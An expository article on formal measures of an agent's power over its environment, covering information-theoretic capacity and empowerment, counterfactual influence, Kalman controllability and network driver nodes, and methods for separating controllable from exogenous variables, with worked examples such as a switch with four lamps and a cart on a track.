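# Formal definitions of an agent's power over its environment

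## Agents, environments and what "power" could mean

An agent's power over its environment is the extent to which its actions could make a difference to what happens. A driver has a lot of power over where a car goes but none over the weather. Researchers in several fields have tried to turn this everyday idea into a number. Control theorists, who study how to steer machines and other systems, work out which states an operator can reach. Information theorists count how many outcomes an agent can produce and tell apart, and the measure called empowerment comes from that tradition. Decision theorists ask how many different goals an agent could achieve. These definitions mostly agree on easy cases but disagree on harder ones, partly because "power" and "control" each cover several ideas in ordinary speech. All of them require dividing the world into an agent and everything else.

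### The loop of actions and observations

Agent and environment are usually separated by a loop in which the agent emits an action, receives an observation, and then emits another action. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) gives one of the simplest versions. It starts with an interface, which is a finite set of actions and a finite set of observations, each with at least two members. A history is an alternating sequence of actions and observations. An agent is a function that takes a history ending in an observation and returns probabilities for the next action, and an environment is a function that takes a history ending in an action and returns probabilities for the next observation. These definitions apply regardless of what the agent or environment is made of. An agent's policy is the rule by which it picks its actions, so on this definition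 the agent is its policy.

Most of what follows uses one small example. An agent has a two-way switch and can see four lamps. Each round, it sets the switch up or down and then sees which lamps are lit.

- The desk lamp follows the switch: up is lit, down is dark.
- The street lamp runs on a timer, and the agent knows the schedule.
- A fair coin, landing afresh each round, decides the third lamp.
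- The scrambled lamp depends on the switch and on a second fair coin, which also lands afresh each round and which the agent never sees. It is lit when exactly one of "switch up" and "hidden coin heads" holds.

The boundary between agent and environment is less obvious than the picture of a loop suggests. In Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning (the study of how agents learn from reward), the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* assigns everything the agent cannot change arbitrarily to the environment, including a robot's motors and an animal's muscles. The boundary marks the limit of the agent's absolute control, not of its knowledge, so the street lamp lies outside even though the agent knows its timetable. Another textbook chapter, *Agents and Environments*, describes an agent that issues a command to buy 12 rolls of paper at $2.10. The agent controls the command,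 but the purchase may still fail because the shop has run out or the price has changed.

The boundary between agent and environment can usually be drawn in more than one reasonable place. A driver's actions could be muscle twitches, turns of the steering wheel, torques on the tyres or choices of destination, and Sutton and Barto's chapter leaves as an exercise whether any of these is the right level. Any number for power depends on how the agent and environment are modelled. In *Agency from a Causal Perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues describe a Mr Jones who waters his lawn with a sprinkler. If the sprinkler breaks, he has no agency relative to a model that contains only the sprinkler and the grass, though he can still walk around his garden.

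Several definitions need more structure than the basic agent-environment loop, and most of them use a Markov decision process, in which the environment is always in one of a set of states. When the agent takes action a in state s, the next state is s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a). These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state must include anything about the past that affects what happens next. A policy then gives the probability π(a | s) of taking each action a in each state s.

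The agent also receives a reward at each step, a single number, and its goal is to maximise the expected value of

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where the discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later. A reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9 and only 2 when γ is 0.5.

The chapter's example is a robot that collects empty cans and has a battery that is either high or low. When the battery is low, the robot can choose its next state with certainty, because waiting keeps the battery low and recharging makes it high. It can also search for cans and risk running out of charge. When the battery is high, no action is certain to make it low, because waiting keeps it high and searching drains it only with some probability. The transition probabilities determine all of this, regardless of the rewards. Some measures of power use only the transition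 probabilities, while goal-based measures also use rewards.

### Entropy, mutual information and channel capacity

Information theory supplies three quantities that recur in this literature, and Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, set them out in a convenient form. Entropy measures uncertainty about a variable X before anyone observes it:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Entropy is measured here in bits, and a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, because guessing heads is usually right, and a two-headed coin has 0 bits.

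Mutual information is the drop in uncertainty about one variable that comes from learning another:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

The last term is the uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. Suppose a loose wire makes the desk lamp do the opposite of the switch one time in ten, and the agent sets the switch up half the time. The lamp is then lit half the time, so H(Y) is 1 bit. Knowing the switch position leaves a 10% chance of being wrong about the lamp, which is an uncertainty of 0.47 bits. The mutual information is the difference, about 0.53 bits. It is symmetric, so the switch and the lamp each provide the same amount of information about the other.

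Channel capacity is the largest mutual information that any pattern of inputs can achieve:

C = max over p(x) of I(X;Y)

The probability of each output given each input stays fixed, and only the frequency of the inputs varies. For example, a failing bulb is always dark with the switch down and lights half the time with the switch up. If the agent uses both positions equally, the mutual information is 0.311 bits. If it sets the switch up only 40% of the time, the bulb is lit in 20% of rounds, H(Y) is 0.722 bits, H(Y|X) is 0.4 bits, and the mutual information rises to 0.322 bits. No other input frequencies give a higher value, so the capacity is 0.322 bits.

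The gap between mutual information and capacity can be much wider than that. An agent that always leaves a working desk lamp on has zero mutual information with it, because neither the switch nor the lamp ever varies, but the capacity is still one bit. In *Quantifying Causal Influences*, Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013) describe mutual information as measuring factual influence and capacity as measuring potential influence. They prefer to measure factual influence when estimating the strength of causal links in data, because capacity also counts settings that rarely or never occur, which makes it hard to estimate. For power, capacity is probably the better choice, because an agent that never touches the switch could still turn the lamp off at any moment, and mutual information doesn't capture that ability. Salge and colleagues accordingly assume that whatever chooses the action is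 free to act, regardless of the agent's habits.

### Had it acted otherwise

Neither quantity measures influence when it is computed from a record of what happened. Suppose the agent always sets its switch up at dusk, just as the timer lights the street lamp, and down again at dawn. If day and night are equally long, the record shows one bit of mutual information between the switch and the street lamp, but the agent has no influence on the lamp because the time of day determines both.

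A claim about an agent's power is a claim about what would follow if the agent did something else. Philosophers usually use a barometer to show that correlation is not enough. Falling air pressure both moves the needle and brings the storm, so the needle's movement and the storm are correlated, but nobody can bring on a storm by moving the needle (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Causation and Manipulability*). Abel and colleagues likewise ask how much could have changed had the agent acted differently.

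The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the standard notation for this. P(y | x) is the probability of y among the cases where X happened to be x. P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y when something sets X to x, regardless of what would normally have set it. Because of the dusk habit, the probability that the street lamp is lit given "switch up" is 1. Given "do(switch up)" at a random hour, it is one half, the same as for "do(switch down)".

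The "do" requires a surgical intervention, one that changes X independently of the other causes of the outcome and affects the outcome only through X. An agent's free choice can fail both conditions. The philosophers Peter Menzies and Huw Price built a theory of causation in 1993 on roughly the idea that free choice is enough, and the encyclopedia entry explains why it fails. An experimenter can look at the air pressure and freely choose to set the barometer to match, which leaves the barometer correlated with the pressure. A freely chosen act can also reach the outcome by another route, as when patients recover because someone gave them a pill, whatever was in it.

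This matters more for agents than for barometers, because what agents observe constantly influences how they act. Salge and colleagues allow a calculation from recorded actions and observations only where one can rule out both a common cause and any influence of the observations on the actions.

### Influence, power, regulation and agency

Even with a notion of intervention, "control" can mean quite different things. In *Control* (2022), the researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who posts as tsvibt, considers several candidate definitions. Control might mean that one element makes another do something, that it determines the behaviour of an assembly of elements (causally, counterfactually or in some other sense), that it modifies another element's state, or that it selects something by a criterion. Benson-Tilsen finds none of these satisfying, because "makes", "determines", "modifies" and "selects"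 are about as unclear as "control" itself. Some of the definitions are also too broad, since they would count a person who reads a message and sensibly updates a belief as controlled by the message.

A commenter, Kennaway, raised a different objection, arguing that control means holding some measurable property near a reference value despite disturbances. This requires a variable, a way to sense it, a reference value, a range of actions, and a rule for choosing whichever action shrinks the gap between the variable and the reference value. By this definition, an avalanche determines the fate of the village below it but does not control it, because it would come down the same way if the village were not there and would not veer towards the houses if its path missed them. Ice that splits a rock does not control anything either, but slate workers do when they leave slabs out to freeze to get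 thin sheets.

The avalanche has causal influence, then, and what Kennaway describes is better called regulation. Both differ from potential power, meaning what an agent could bring about if it chose freely among its actions. An agent that never touches its desk lamp has power over it and regulates nothing. Regulation can also hide other influences. In a case from the same essay, someone sets a thermostat to 90°F and switches on a window air conditioner. The room gets hot regardless. The air conditioner barely shifts the temperature, yet it forces the furnace to work noticeably harder, so anyone watching only the temperature would underrate it. (How to find out which variables a system is regulating is a problem in its own right.)

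Potential power has been discussed longest in political theory. Lukes and Haglund (2005), in *Power and Luck*, quote Brian Barry's definition of power as an "ability to change outcomes from what they would otherwise have been" in the direction one desires. Barry separates this from luck, the probability of getting what you want without trying, and from decisiveness, the increase in that probability if you try. If a timer turns on the streetlight every night, an agent that wants its street lit is lucky but not decisive, because trying would not make that outcome more likely.

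Keith Dowding extended the idea to whole groups. On Dowding's account, capitalists are "systematically lucky" to the extent that governments protect business interests without business having to act, though they may also be powerful. Lukes and Haglund reply that capitalists constrain politicians just by carrying on with business, since a government's electoral prospects depend on what capitalists do. In terms of the loop, much of this disagreement is about which actions belong in the interface. If ordinary investment decisions count as actions, and withholding investment would have changed the policy, then investors have power over the policy whether or not they intend to influence it.

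Agency requires more than power. MacDermott and colleagues treat agency as goal-directedness, with three main ingredients. The first is freedom, which means only that a decision could go more than one way. Mr Jones, for example, can water his lawn or not. The second is influence, which he has because his watering makes the grass greener. The third, and for them the most important, is adaptation. Mr Jones waters because it makes the grass green, and he would probably stop if someone replaced his lawn with grass that needed no water. The avalanche has influence but lacks freedom and adaptation. An agent that flips its switch at random has freedom and influence but lacks adaptation, and its potential power over the desk lamp is as great as that of an agent with a plan. The agent of the bare loop need not be goal-directed in this sense, since any system that receives observations and emits actions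 qualifies.

### The scrambled lamp

| Lamp | Can the agent foresee it? | Would flipping the switch change it? | Can the agent choose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desk lamp | yes | yes | yes |
| Street lamp | yes | no | no |
| Coin lamp | no | no | no |
| Scrambled lamp | no | yes | no |

Three of the lamps are easy cases, but the scrambled lamp is a problem for the phrase "had it acted otherwise". Setting the switch the other way would always have changed whether the lamp was lit, so in that sense the agent makes as much difference to it as to the desk lamp. But the agent cannot choose whether the lamp is lit, because it comes on half the time whatever the agent does.

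Logicians call the lamp's rule "exclusive or". *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (2012) uses it as the standard example of information that exists only in combination: with two fair and independent inputs, either input alone gives 0 bits about the output, and the two together give 1 bit. For Janzing and colleagues the same arrangement counts against two common measures of causal strength, because these return zero for a causal link that is plainly there once the other input is held fixed. Work on the philosophy of ability pulls the other way. *Adaptive abilities* (2023), *Adaptive abilities* (2023)

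ties the word "ability" to sufficiently reliable and controlled success, and an agent that manages to light a lamp half the time, whatever it does, has nothing of the kind.

The puzzle depends on tossing the hidden coin again each round. If the coin stayed the same between rounds, the agent could work out which face was up by looking at the lamp once, and from the second round on it could turn the lamp on or off at will.

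### What a good measure should get right

Janzing and colleagues listed the properties they wanted from a measure of causal strength before judging existing measures. The same procedure suits definitions of power, and five tests seem reasonable.

- The measure should be zero when there is no choice. That covers an agent with only one available action, and also an agent whose environment ignores everything it does.
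- It should give no credit for events that would happen anyway. Barry's distinction between power and luck applies here: if Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, Mexico is luckier, and no more powerful for it.
- It should treat noise sensibly. A desk lamp with a loose wire should score below a healthy one and above a disconnected one. Randomness in the environment should add nothing by itself: the coin lamp has a full bit of entropy, and none of it is the agent's doing. What to say about the scrambled lamp is the hard part of this test.
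- It should allow comparisons between agents of different kinds. Salge and colleagues want a single formalism to cover money in a bank account, social status among chimpanzees and the sugar concentration around a bacterium. A common unit helps, but the comparison is still only as good as the choice of interface on each side.
- It should state its time horizon. Abel and colleagues observe that a car with a full tank can realise more outcomes than one with an empty tank. Between a full tank and a quarter-full one, the difference over the next minute is nil, and over a day's drive it may be several hundred kilometres.

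## Controllability: which states an agent can steer a system to

Control theorists describe an agent's power over a system by the states the agent could bring it to. The engineer Rudolf Kalman developed this idea in the early 1960s. He defined a system as controllable if, for every pair of states, some sequence of inputs takes it from the first to the second in finite time. This definition describes potential power, because such a sequence only has to exist, even if the agent never chooses it.

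### The rank test

Kalman's test applies to linear systems, in which the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the input:

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t)

Here x is a list of n numbers that describes the state, and u is the agent's input. The matrix A holds the system's own dynamics, meaning what it would do if the agent left it alone, and B holds the effect of the input. Applying the rule twice gives

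x(2) = A²x(0) + ABu(0) + Bu(1)

and applying it n times gives

x(n) = Aⁿx(0) + Aⁿ⁻¹Bu(0) + … + ABu(n−2) + Bu(n−1)

The term Aⁿx(0) is where the system would have drifted anyway. Everything else is a weighted sum of the columns of B, AB, A²B and so on, and the agent picks the weights. It can therefore reach every state exactly when the columns of

[B, AB, A²B, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B]

point in n independent directions, or in other words when this matrix has rank n. More than n steps would not help, because Aⁿ is itself a weighted sum of lower powers of A (the Cayley–Hamilton theorem), so AⁿB adds no new direction.

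Take a cart on a frictionless track, with position and velocity as its state. At each step the position changes by the current velocity, and the agent's push changes the velocity:

A = [[1, 1], [0, 1]], B = [0, 1]

A push at first changes only the velocity, in the direction B = (0, 1). One step later it has also moved the cart, so its effect is in the direction AB = (1, 1). These two directions are linearly independent, so the rank is 2 and two pushes can reach any state. To go from rest at the origin to position p and velocity v, the agent pushes by p and then by v − p.

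A small network that fails the test appears in Liu and Barabási (2015), in *Control Principles of Complex Networks*. An agent drives a central node, which in turn drives two others that have no dynamics of their own. Whatever signal the agent sends, the two outer nodes rise and fall in a fixed proportion, so the agent can never set them independently. The rank is 2 and the state has three dimensions. (How to split such a system into the part an agent can steer and the part it can't is a matter for the next section.)

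### What it costs to get there

The rank test gives a sensible answer for an agent with no influence, since the rank is 0 when B is all zeros, but it is a very coarse measure of power. If the cart's motor were a thousand times weaker, B would be [0, 0.001] and the rank would still be 2, although every push would have to be a thousand times larger. Liu and Barabási describe a graded version called control centrality, which is the number of dimensions an agent could control through a single node of a network. Control centrality distinguishes a node that controls only itself from one that controls ten dimensions, but it gives the strong and weak motors the same score.

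The usual remedy is to count effort. Control theorists add up the squares of the inputs and call the total the control energy, even where it has nothing to do with physical energy. The least energy needed to reach a state comes from a matrix called the controllability Gramian:

W = BBᵀ + (AB)(AB)ᵀ + (A²B)(A²B)ᵀ + …

The sum has one term for each step the agent is allowed, and ᵀ means swapping rows and columns. If d is the difference between the target and the state the system would have reached on its own, the minimum energy is dᵀW⁻¹d.

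For the cart over two steps, the terms are [[0, 0], [0, 1]] and [[1, 1], [1, 1]], so W = [[1, 1], [1, 2]]. Its inverse is [[2, −1], [−1, 1]]. Starting from rest at the origin, the energy to reach position p and velocity v is

2p² − 2pv + v²

Reaching "position 1, at rest" takes 2 units of effort, because the agent needs one push to start the cart and an equal one to stop it. Reaching "position 0, velocity 1" takes 1 unit, because the agent needs only a single push at the last moment.

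Because d leaves out the drift, the agent gets no credit for what would have happened anyway. A cart that starts at the origin with velocity 1 will reach position 2 after two steps without any input, still at velocity 1. An agent that wants the cart in that state is, in Barry's terms, lucky.

The control energy needed to reach a state also depends on the horizon. With three steps, the Gramian is [[5, 3], [3, 3]]. Reaching "position 1, at rest" now takes only 0.5, since the agent can push by a half, coast for a step, and push back by a half. The energy for "position 0, velocity 1" falls only to about 0.83, so "position 1, at rest" takes less energy of the two over three steps, though it took twice as much over two. Liu and Barabási report that in some systems the energy levels off as the horizon grows, because the agent has to work against a pull back towards a resting point however long it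 takes.

### Turning the Gramian into one number

A Gramian gives the minimum control energy needed to reach each target state, so comparing two agents requires a summary of each agent's Gramian. Three common summaries are the smallest eigenvalue, the trace and the determinant.

The smallest eigenvalue determines how much energy the worst case requires. Among all targets at distance 1 from where the system would have drifted, the hardest to reach requires energy equal to one divided by this eigenvalue. The cart's eigenvalues over two steps are about 2.62 and 0.38, so its hardest target requires about 2.62 units of energy. The trace, which is the sum of the eigenvalues, measures the total response to unit pushes and can be large even when some direction is out of reach. The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues, and its square root is proportional to the volume of states the agent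 can reach with one unit of energy. It is zero if even one direction is out of reach.

Two of these summaries depend heavily on the choice of units. Suppose a second machine has the Gramian [[0.25, 0], [0, 4]] over the same two steps, so its position is harder to change than the cart's and its velocity is easier to change. The table compares the two machines with position in metres and then in centimetres, keeping velocity in metres per step.

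| Summary | Cart (m) | Rival (m) | Cart (cm) | Rival (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest eigenvalue | 0.38 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 4 |
| Trace | 3 | 4.25 | 10,002 | 2,504 |
| Determinant | 1 | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

In metres, the cart scores better than the other machine on the smallest eigenvalue and worse on the trace. In centimetres, both comparisons are reversed, although the machines and the energy needed to reach any particular physical state are the same. The change of units alters only which states count as being at distance 1.

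The determinant does better here, because a change of units multiplies both machines' scores by the same factor. That only works for machines with the same state variables, however. There is no obvious way to compare the determinant for a cart with the determinant for a chemical plant, so the demand for comparisons between different kinds of agent remains unmet. (Noise supplies a natural scale, which is how the Gramian comes to be linked to channel capacity in the section on empowerment.)

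This is less of a problem for engineers working on a single system, who use such summaries to decide where to attach a limited number of inputs. Liu and Barabási list the logarithm of the determinant, the rank, and the trace of the inverse, all of which show diminishing returns as inputs are added. An engineer can therefore choose inputs one at a time with a guaranteed limit on how far the result falls short of the best possible. Researchers have tried this approach on a model of the European power grid.

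### Observability

Kalman's definition assumes that the agent knows the system's initial state. The matching property for sensors is observability. A system is observable if its outputs over time, together with the known inputs, determine its initial state. If the sensors read y = Cx, the first reading depends on the initial state through C, the next through CA, and so on. The system is observable when the matrices C, CA, …, CAⁿ⁻¹, stacked on top of each other, have rank n, which is the controllability test with the matrices transposed.

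If the cart has a position sensor, then C = [1, 0] and CA = [1, 1]. The matrix with rows C and CA has rank 2, so the agent can work out both position and velocity from two readings. With only a speedometer, C and CA are both [0, 1], so the rank is 1 and the agent cannot determine the cart's position from any number of readings.

Controllability doesn't depend on what an agent can observe, so an agent with only the speedometer has as much control over the cart, in Kalman's sense, as one with the position sensor. For any starting point, some series of pushes brings the cart to the origin. But the agent with only the speedometer doesn't know which pushes those are, so it seems odd to say that it has the same power.

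### Nonlinear systems, limits and noise

Most real systems are not linear, but a linear approximation near a resting point is often enough to establish controllability. If the approximation is controllable, the real system is too, at least near that point. This test shows, for example, that a stick balanced upright on a hand is controllable near its upright position.

The linear approximation can also fail the rank test when the real system is controllable. Liu and Barabási give the example of a car with four state variables (two for position, one for heading and one for the angle of the front wheels) and two inputs, steering and driving. In the linear approximation around pointing straight ahead, the car can roll forwards and turn its wheels, but it cannot move sideways or change its heading. Real drivers do both by combining manoeuvres. Steering, driving, steering back and reversing turns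 the car slightly, and alternating this sequence with driving moves it sideways, as in parallel parking. These movements depend on the order of the inputs, which the rank test on the approximation does not take into account.

Other nonlinear systems let the agent move in every direction only in a weak sense. For example, an agent might control one variable directly while a second grows at a rate equal to the square of the first. The agent can speed up or slow down the second variable's growth but can never reverse it. No general test separates these cases. Even for networks of on-off switches, finding the inputs that lead to a given state is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known and there probably isn't one.

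Even in linear systems, limits on the inputs can delay reaching a state or make it unreachable. The cart can reach "position 10, at rest" in two steps, with pushes of 10 and −10. If no push can exceed 1, it needs seven steps, since six get it no further than 9. In an unstable system, more time may not help. The system x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t) is controllable by the rank test, but suppose u must stay between −1 and 1. Starting from x = 2, applying u = −1 at every step gives 3, then 5, then 9, so the agent can never bring the system back to zero.

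When a system is noisy, an agent can usually only get near its target, or reach it with some probability. The minimum-energy inputs are particularly sensitive to noise because the agent computes them in advance and doesn't correct them along the way. Liu and Barabási note that engineers therefore tend to use feedback, adjusting each input to what has happened so far.

The scrambled lamp is an extreme case. Without the hidden coin, it would be as controllable as the desk lamp. For any sequence of coin tosses, some sequence of switch positions would still produce whatever pattern of light the agent wants, but the agent would have to know the tosses to find it.

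### How many nodes must an agent drive?

A more basic difficulty in applying the rank test to a large network, such as the genes in a cell, is that nobody knows most of the numbers in A. But researchers often know which nodes influence which, and in the 1970s C.-T. Lin showed that this can be enough to assess controllability. A network is structurally controllable if it passes Kalman's test for some choice of strengths for its existing links, and if it passes for one choice, it passes for almost all of them.

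*Controllability of complex networks* (Liu, Slotine and Barabási, 2011) uses this idea to calculate the smallest number of driver nodes, the nodes that must each receive an independent signal for an outside controller to steer the whole network. The method finds the largest set of links in which no two share a starting node or an ending node. Any node where no link in the set ends needs its own signal. In a chain, each node passes the signal to the next, so one driver is enough. In a star with a hub and three outer nodes, the set can contain only one link, so three drivers are needed.

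Liu and colleagues applied the method to 37 real networks. They also rewired each network twice, once at random and once keeping each node's number of incoming and outgoing links. The table gives the share of nodes that must be drivers in five of the networks.

| Network | Nodes | Real network | Rewired, link counts kept | Rewired at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yeast gene regulation (larger of two) | 4,441 | 96.5% | 96.5% | 8.3% |
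| Texas power grid | 4,889 | 32.5% | 28.7% | 39.6% |
| Roundworm neurons | 297 | 16.5% | 9.8% | 0.3% |
| Slashdot users | 82,168 | 4.5% | 27.8% | 0.002% |
| Staff of a manufacturing firm | 77 | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

The gene networks needed drivers at about 80% or more of their nodes, while at the manufacturing firm a single person would be enough. This surprised Liu and colleagues, because gene networks regulate cells and might be expected to need few drivers. They concluded that the number of drivers depends mainly on how many links each node has, and hardly on where the links go. This holds well across networks whose driver counts differ by orders of magnitude, but it is less exact for individual networks, as the Slashdot row shows.

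Earlier work found that driver nodes tend not to be the best-connected nodes in a network. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2014), in *Structural Controllability of Complex Networks Based on Preferential Matching*, objected that a network usually has many minimum sets of driver nodes and that this work had examined only a few of them. Their algorithm found minimum sets made up of nodes with a medium or high number of links.

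### The objection from each node's own dynamics

Cowan, Chastain and colleagues (2011) raised a more serious objection in *Nodal dynamics, not degree distributions, determine the structural controllability of complex networks*. They accepted the mathematics but disputed the model, because the network data mostly contained no links from a node to itself. Omitting these links amounts to assuming that a node left alone stays exactly as it is, which real nodes rarely do. For example, molecules break down, and a neuron without input returns to its baseline.

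Adding such decay links every node to itself. These self-links share no starting or ending nodes and together cover the whole network, so a single independent signal is enough to control any network, however it is wired, though that signal may have to go to several nodes. Cowan and colleagues called the conclusion that real networks are this easy to control neither reasonable nor practical, and took it as a reason to doubt that structural controllability was the right tool.

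A single control signal can steer two states to different values. For example, two rooms share one heating and cooling system, and each hour the first room keeps 50% of its extra warmth while the second keeps 90%. To make the first room one degree warmer after two hours and leave the second unchanged, the agent cools both by 2.5 degrees and then heats both by 2.25. The first room loses more of the cooling before the heating starts, so it ends up warmer. The energy is about 11. If the rooms keep 90% and 91% instead, the same result is still possible in theory, but the agent must cool both by 100 degrees and then heat them by 91, at an energy of about 18,000. If both rooms keep the same share, the agent cannot warm the first while leaving the second unchanged.

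Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2014), including two of the original three researchers, replied in *Individual dynamics induces symmetry in network controllability*. They called the one-signal result "specious" and traced it to the assumption that every node's decay rate is an independent number. If all the nodes decay at the same rate, the number of drivers is the same as with no decay. If there are several different rates, the number of drivers falls, and it is lowest when equal numbers of nodes have each rate. If every node has its own rate, one driver is enough, as Cowan and colleagues had found.

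The two sides agree about what follows from each assumption but disagree about which assumption suits real networks. Exactly equal decay rates seem unlikely in a cell, which favours Cowan and colleagues' count. But where the rates are nearly equal, the example of the rooms suggests that control through a single signal would take too much energy to be useful, so the original count may be a better guide to what is practical.

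Later work has mostly chosen one assumption and proceeded from it. *Structure-based control of complex networks with nonlinear dynamics* (2016) leaves decay out of the wiring diagram because including it would predict one driver for every network. *Controlling network dynamics* (2020), a review, repeats the finding about link counts. *Parallelized multidimensional analytic framework applied to mammary epithelial cells uncovers regulatory principles* (2023) uses the 2011 matching method to look for important nodes in breast cells.

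Other modelling choices can matter just as much. *Controlling edge dynamics in complex networks* (Nepusz and Vicsek, 2011) puts the changing quantities on the links instead of the nodes. In its survey of 38 real networks, gene regulation needed few drivers, and most networks were easier to control than random ones of the same size, the reverse of what Liu and colleagues had found. *Control of complex networks requires both structure and dynamics* (2015) uses networks of on-off switches, including a model of the genes that lay out a fruit fly's body segments, to argue that control depends on a network's dynamics as well as its structure.

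Cowan and colleagues thought it more useful to ask whether a system is *almost* uncontrollable, so that steering it would take impractically large inputs. They also pointed out that an agent may be able to reach a state but not stay there. The cart can reach position 0 with velocity 1, for example, but that velocity carries it away by the next step. An agent can hold only as many independent quantities at chosen values as it has independent inputs.

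According to Liu and Barabási, when an agent drives a network through a single node, the energy needed to move the network's state in the hardest direction grows exponentially with the number of nodes. When the agent drives every node of a network with a few heavily connected hubs, the energy for the hardest direction grows more slowly than the number of nodes. Liu and Barabási also describe a sharp threshold in the number of inputs, below which attempts to compute a working control signal always fail, even for linear networks that pass Kalman's test.

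## Telling controllable variables from environmental ones

The rank test counts how many dimensions an agent can steer, but it doesn't identify which variables the agent controls. An agent's surroundings usually include both controllable variables, like the desk lamp, and environmental variables, like the street lamp, which its actions don't affect. Researchers have developed at least four ways to tell them apart, each starting from different information: the equations of a system, a record of past actions, the chance to interfere with a variable, or a list of everything the agent and its environment could do.

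### The Kalman decomposition

Suppose a wind w pushes on the cart from the previous section. The wind loses a tenth of its strength at each step and adds to the cart's velocity:

p(t+1) = p(t) + v(t)

v(t+1) = v(t) + w(t) + u(t)

w(t+1) = 0.9w(t)

The state now has three numbers, and the columns for the rank test are

B = (0, 1, 0), AB = (1, 1, 0), A²B = (2, 1, 0)

The last entry is zero in every column, so the rank is 2 out of 3. The agent can bring position and velocity to any values, but its pushes do not affect the wind.

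The Kalman decomposition does the same for any linear system. It starts from the matrices A and B, finds all the directions that the columns B, AB, A²B and so on span, and chooses new coordinates so that the first few run along those directions. In the new coordinates the matrices always have the form

A = [[A₁₁, A₁₂], [0, A₂₂]], B = [B₁, 0]

The zero block in A means the steerable part of the system never affects the rest. The block A₁₂ can be nonzero, so the rest can affect the steerable part, as the wind affects the cart.

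Being pushed around by the wind does not cost the agent its control of the cart. If the cart starts at rest at the origin with a wind of 1 and the agent does nothing, two steps later the cart is at position 1 with velocity 1.9. Pushes of −1 and −0.9 keep it still. Either way the wind has dropped to 0.81. The agent does need to know the wind to choose those pushes, but three readings from a position sensor are enough to work it out. (The full decomposition also splits the state by observability, which gives four parts. With a position sensor, the wind is observable and uncontrollable.)

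An agent can sometimes steer variables individually but not a particular combination of them. In the small network from the previous section, a central node drives two outer nodes in a fixed proportion; for example, one might respond twice as strongly as the other. The agent can bring either outer node to any value, but once its signal has replaced the starting values, the stronger node's value minus twice the weaker node's is always zero. The decomposition identifies this difference as the part the agent can't steer.

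The method leaves more freedom in choosing the controllable variables than the environmental ones. "Position plus five times the wind" is as steerable as position, so either could serve as a controllable coordinate. The wind, up to a change of units, is the only linear combination of the three variables that the agent's pushes don't affect.

The decomposition's weakness is that it depends on a block being exactly zero, so a tiny influence counts as much as a large one. Suppose the moving cart stirs the air slightly, so that w(t+1) = 0.9w(t) + 0.001v(t). The rank is now 3 and the wind counts as controllable. Starting from rest in still air, the agent can raise the wind to 1 in three steps and finish at rest where it began, but this takes pushes of −10,000, 20,000 and −9,990. It seems more sensible to call that wind environmental, but the decomposition has no category for variables the agent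 can barely control. It also requires knowledge of A and B, which an agent still learning about its surroundings doesn't have.

### Learning the split from experience

Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, carried the idea over to Markov decision processes. They split the state into an exogenous part x and an endogenous part e such that

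P(e′, x′ | e, x, a) = P(x′ | x) P(e′ | x, e, a)

The next value of x depends only on its present value, while the next value of e may depend on everything. This restriction on x is the probabilistic version of the zero block in the matrix case.

Their motivating example was a mobile phone network. The operator adjusts the network's settings to reduce the share of users with low bandwidth, but that share depends heavily on how many people are using their phones, which the operator doesn't control. A learning algorithm therefore needs many trials to tell whether a change of settings helped. Suppose the reward is the sum of a part that depends only on the exogenous variables x and a part that can depend on the action. The first part adds the same expected amount whatever the agent does, so a policy that is optimal for the second part is optimal for the whole reward.

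The procedure starts from a record of states, actions, rewards and next states. It looks for directions in the state where, once the present value is known, knowing the action and the rest of the state does not help predict the next value. In the terms of the first section, the mutual information between x′ and the pair (e, a), given x, should be close to zero. This is hard to compute, so Dietterich and colleagues used a measure of partial correlation instead and accepted values below 0.05. One version of the algorithm first tries to treat every dimension as exogenous, then all but one, and so on until a set passes. Another version, which needs less computation, builds the set one direction at a time. The agent then estimates the part of the reward that depends on x and learns from the rest.

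In a simulation built from five days of data on a 105-cell network, learners that used the split finished improving after 165 steps. An ordinary learner had made 73% of the same improvement by then and needed another 90 steps for the rest.

Another experiment resembled the cart in the wind. The exogenous variable followed X(t+1) = 0.9X(t) plus noise, and the endogenous one followed E(t+1) = 0.9E(t) + A(t) + 0.1X(t) plus noise, where A is the action. The agent saw only two mixtures of X and E. The exogenous and endogenous rewards tended to offset each other, so removing the exogenous part should have made the remaining reward noisier and learning slower. It did for a learner given the true split, but learners that estimated the split learned about as fast as the ordinary one. Dietterich and colleagues attributed this to exogenous state that they had not realised was there. That is hard to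 reconcile with the equations, where X is the only exogenous direction because any mixture containing E responds to the action. Perhaps the threshold of 0.05 classed a direction as exogenous when it responded weakly to the action.

How the agent behaves while it collects data also affects whether controllable variables can be told from environmental ones, as with the switch that always goes up at dusk. *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics* (2021) gives an example with two bits, one of which stays fixed throughout a run. The other starts at 1, changes to 0 if the agent takes action 1, and stays the same if it takes action 0. If the agent's choice depends on the fixed bit, the two bits become correlated, and the distribution of next states no longer separates into one factor for each. Many results in this line of work therefore concern policies that ignore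 the exogenous state.

The same paper introduced a harder version of the problem, the exogenous block Markov decision process, in which the agent doesn't see either part of the state directly, but sees something like a camera image that shows both at once. *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* (2022) approaches this with an algorithm called AC-State, which learns to give each image a label while the agent explores. It chooses the labels so that the current label and the label k steps later, for several values of k, together predict the agent's current action as well as possible. Among labellings that predict equally well, it keeps the one with the fewest labels. In the example of the four lamps, the labels would ignore the street lamp, because knowing whether it is lit doesn't help to predict what an exploring agent did with its switch.

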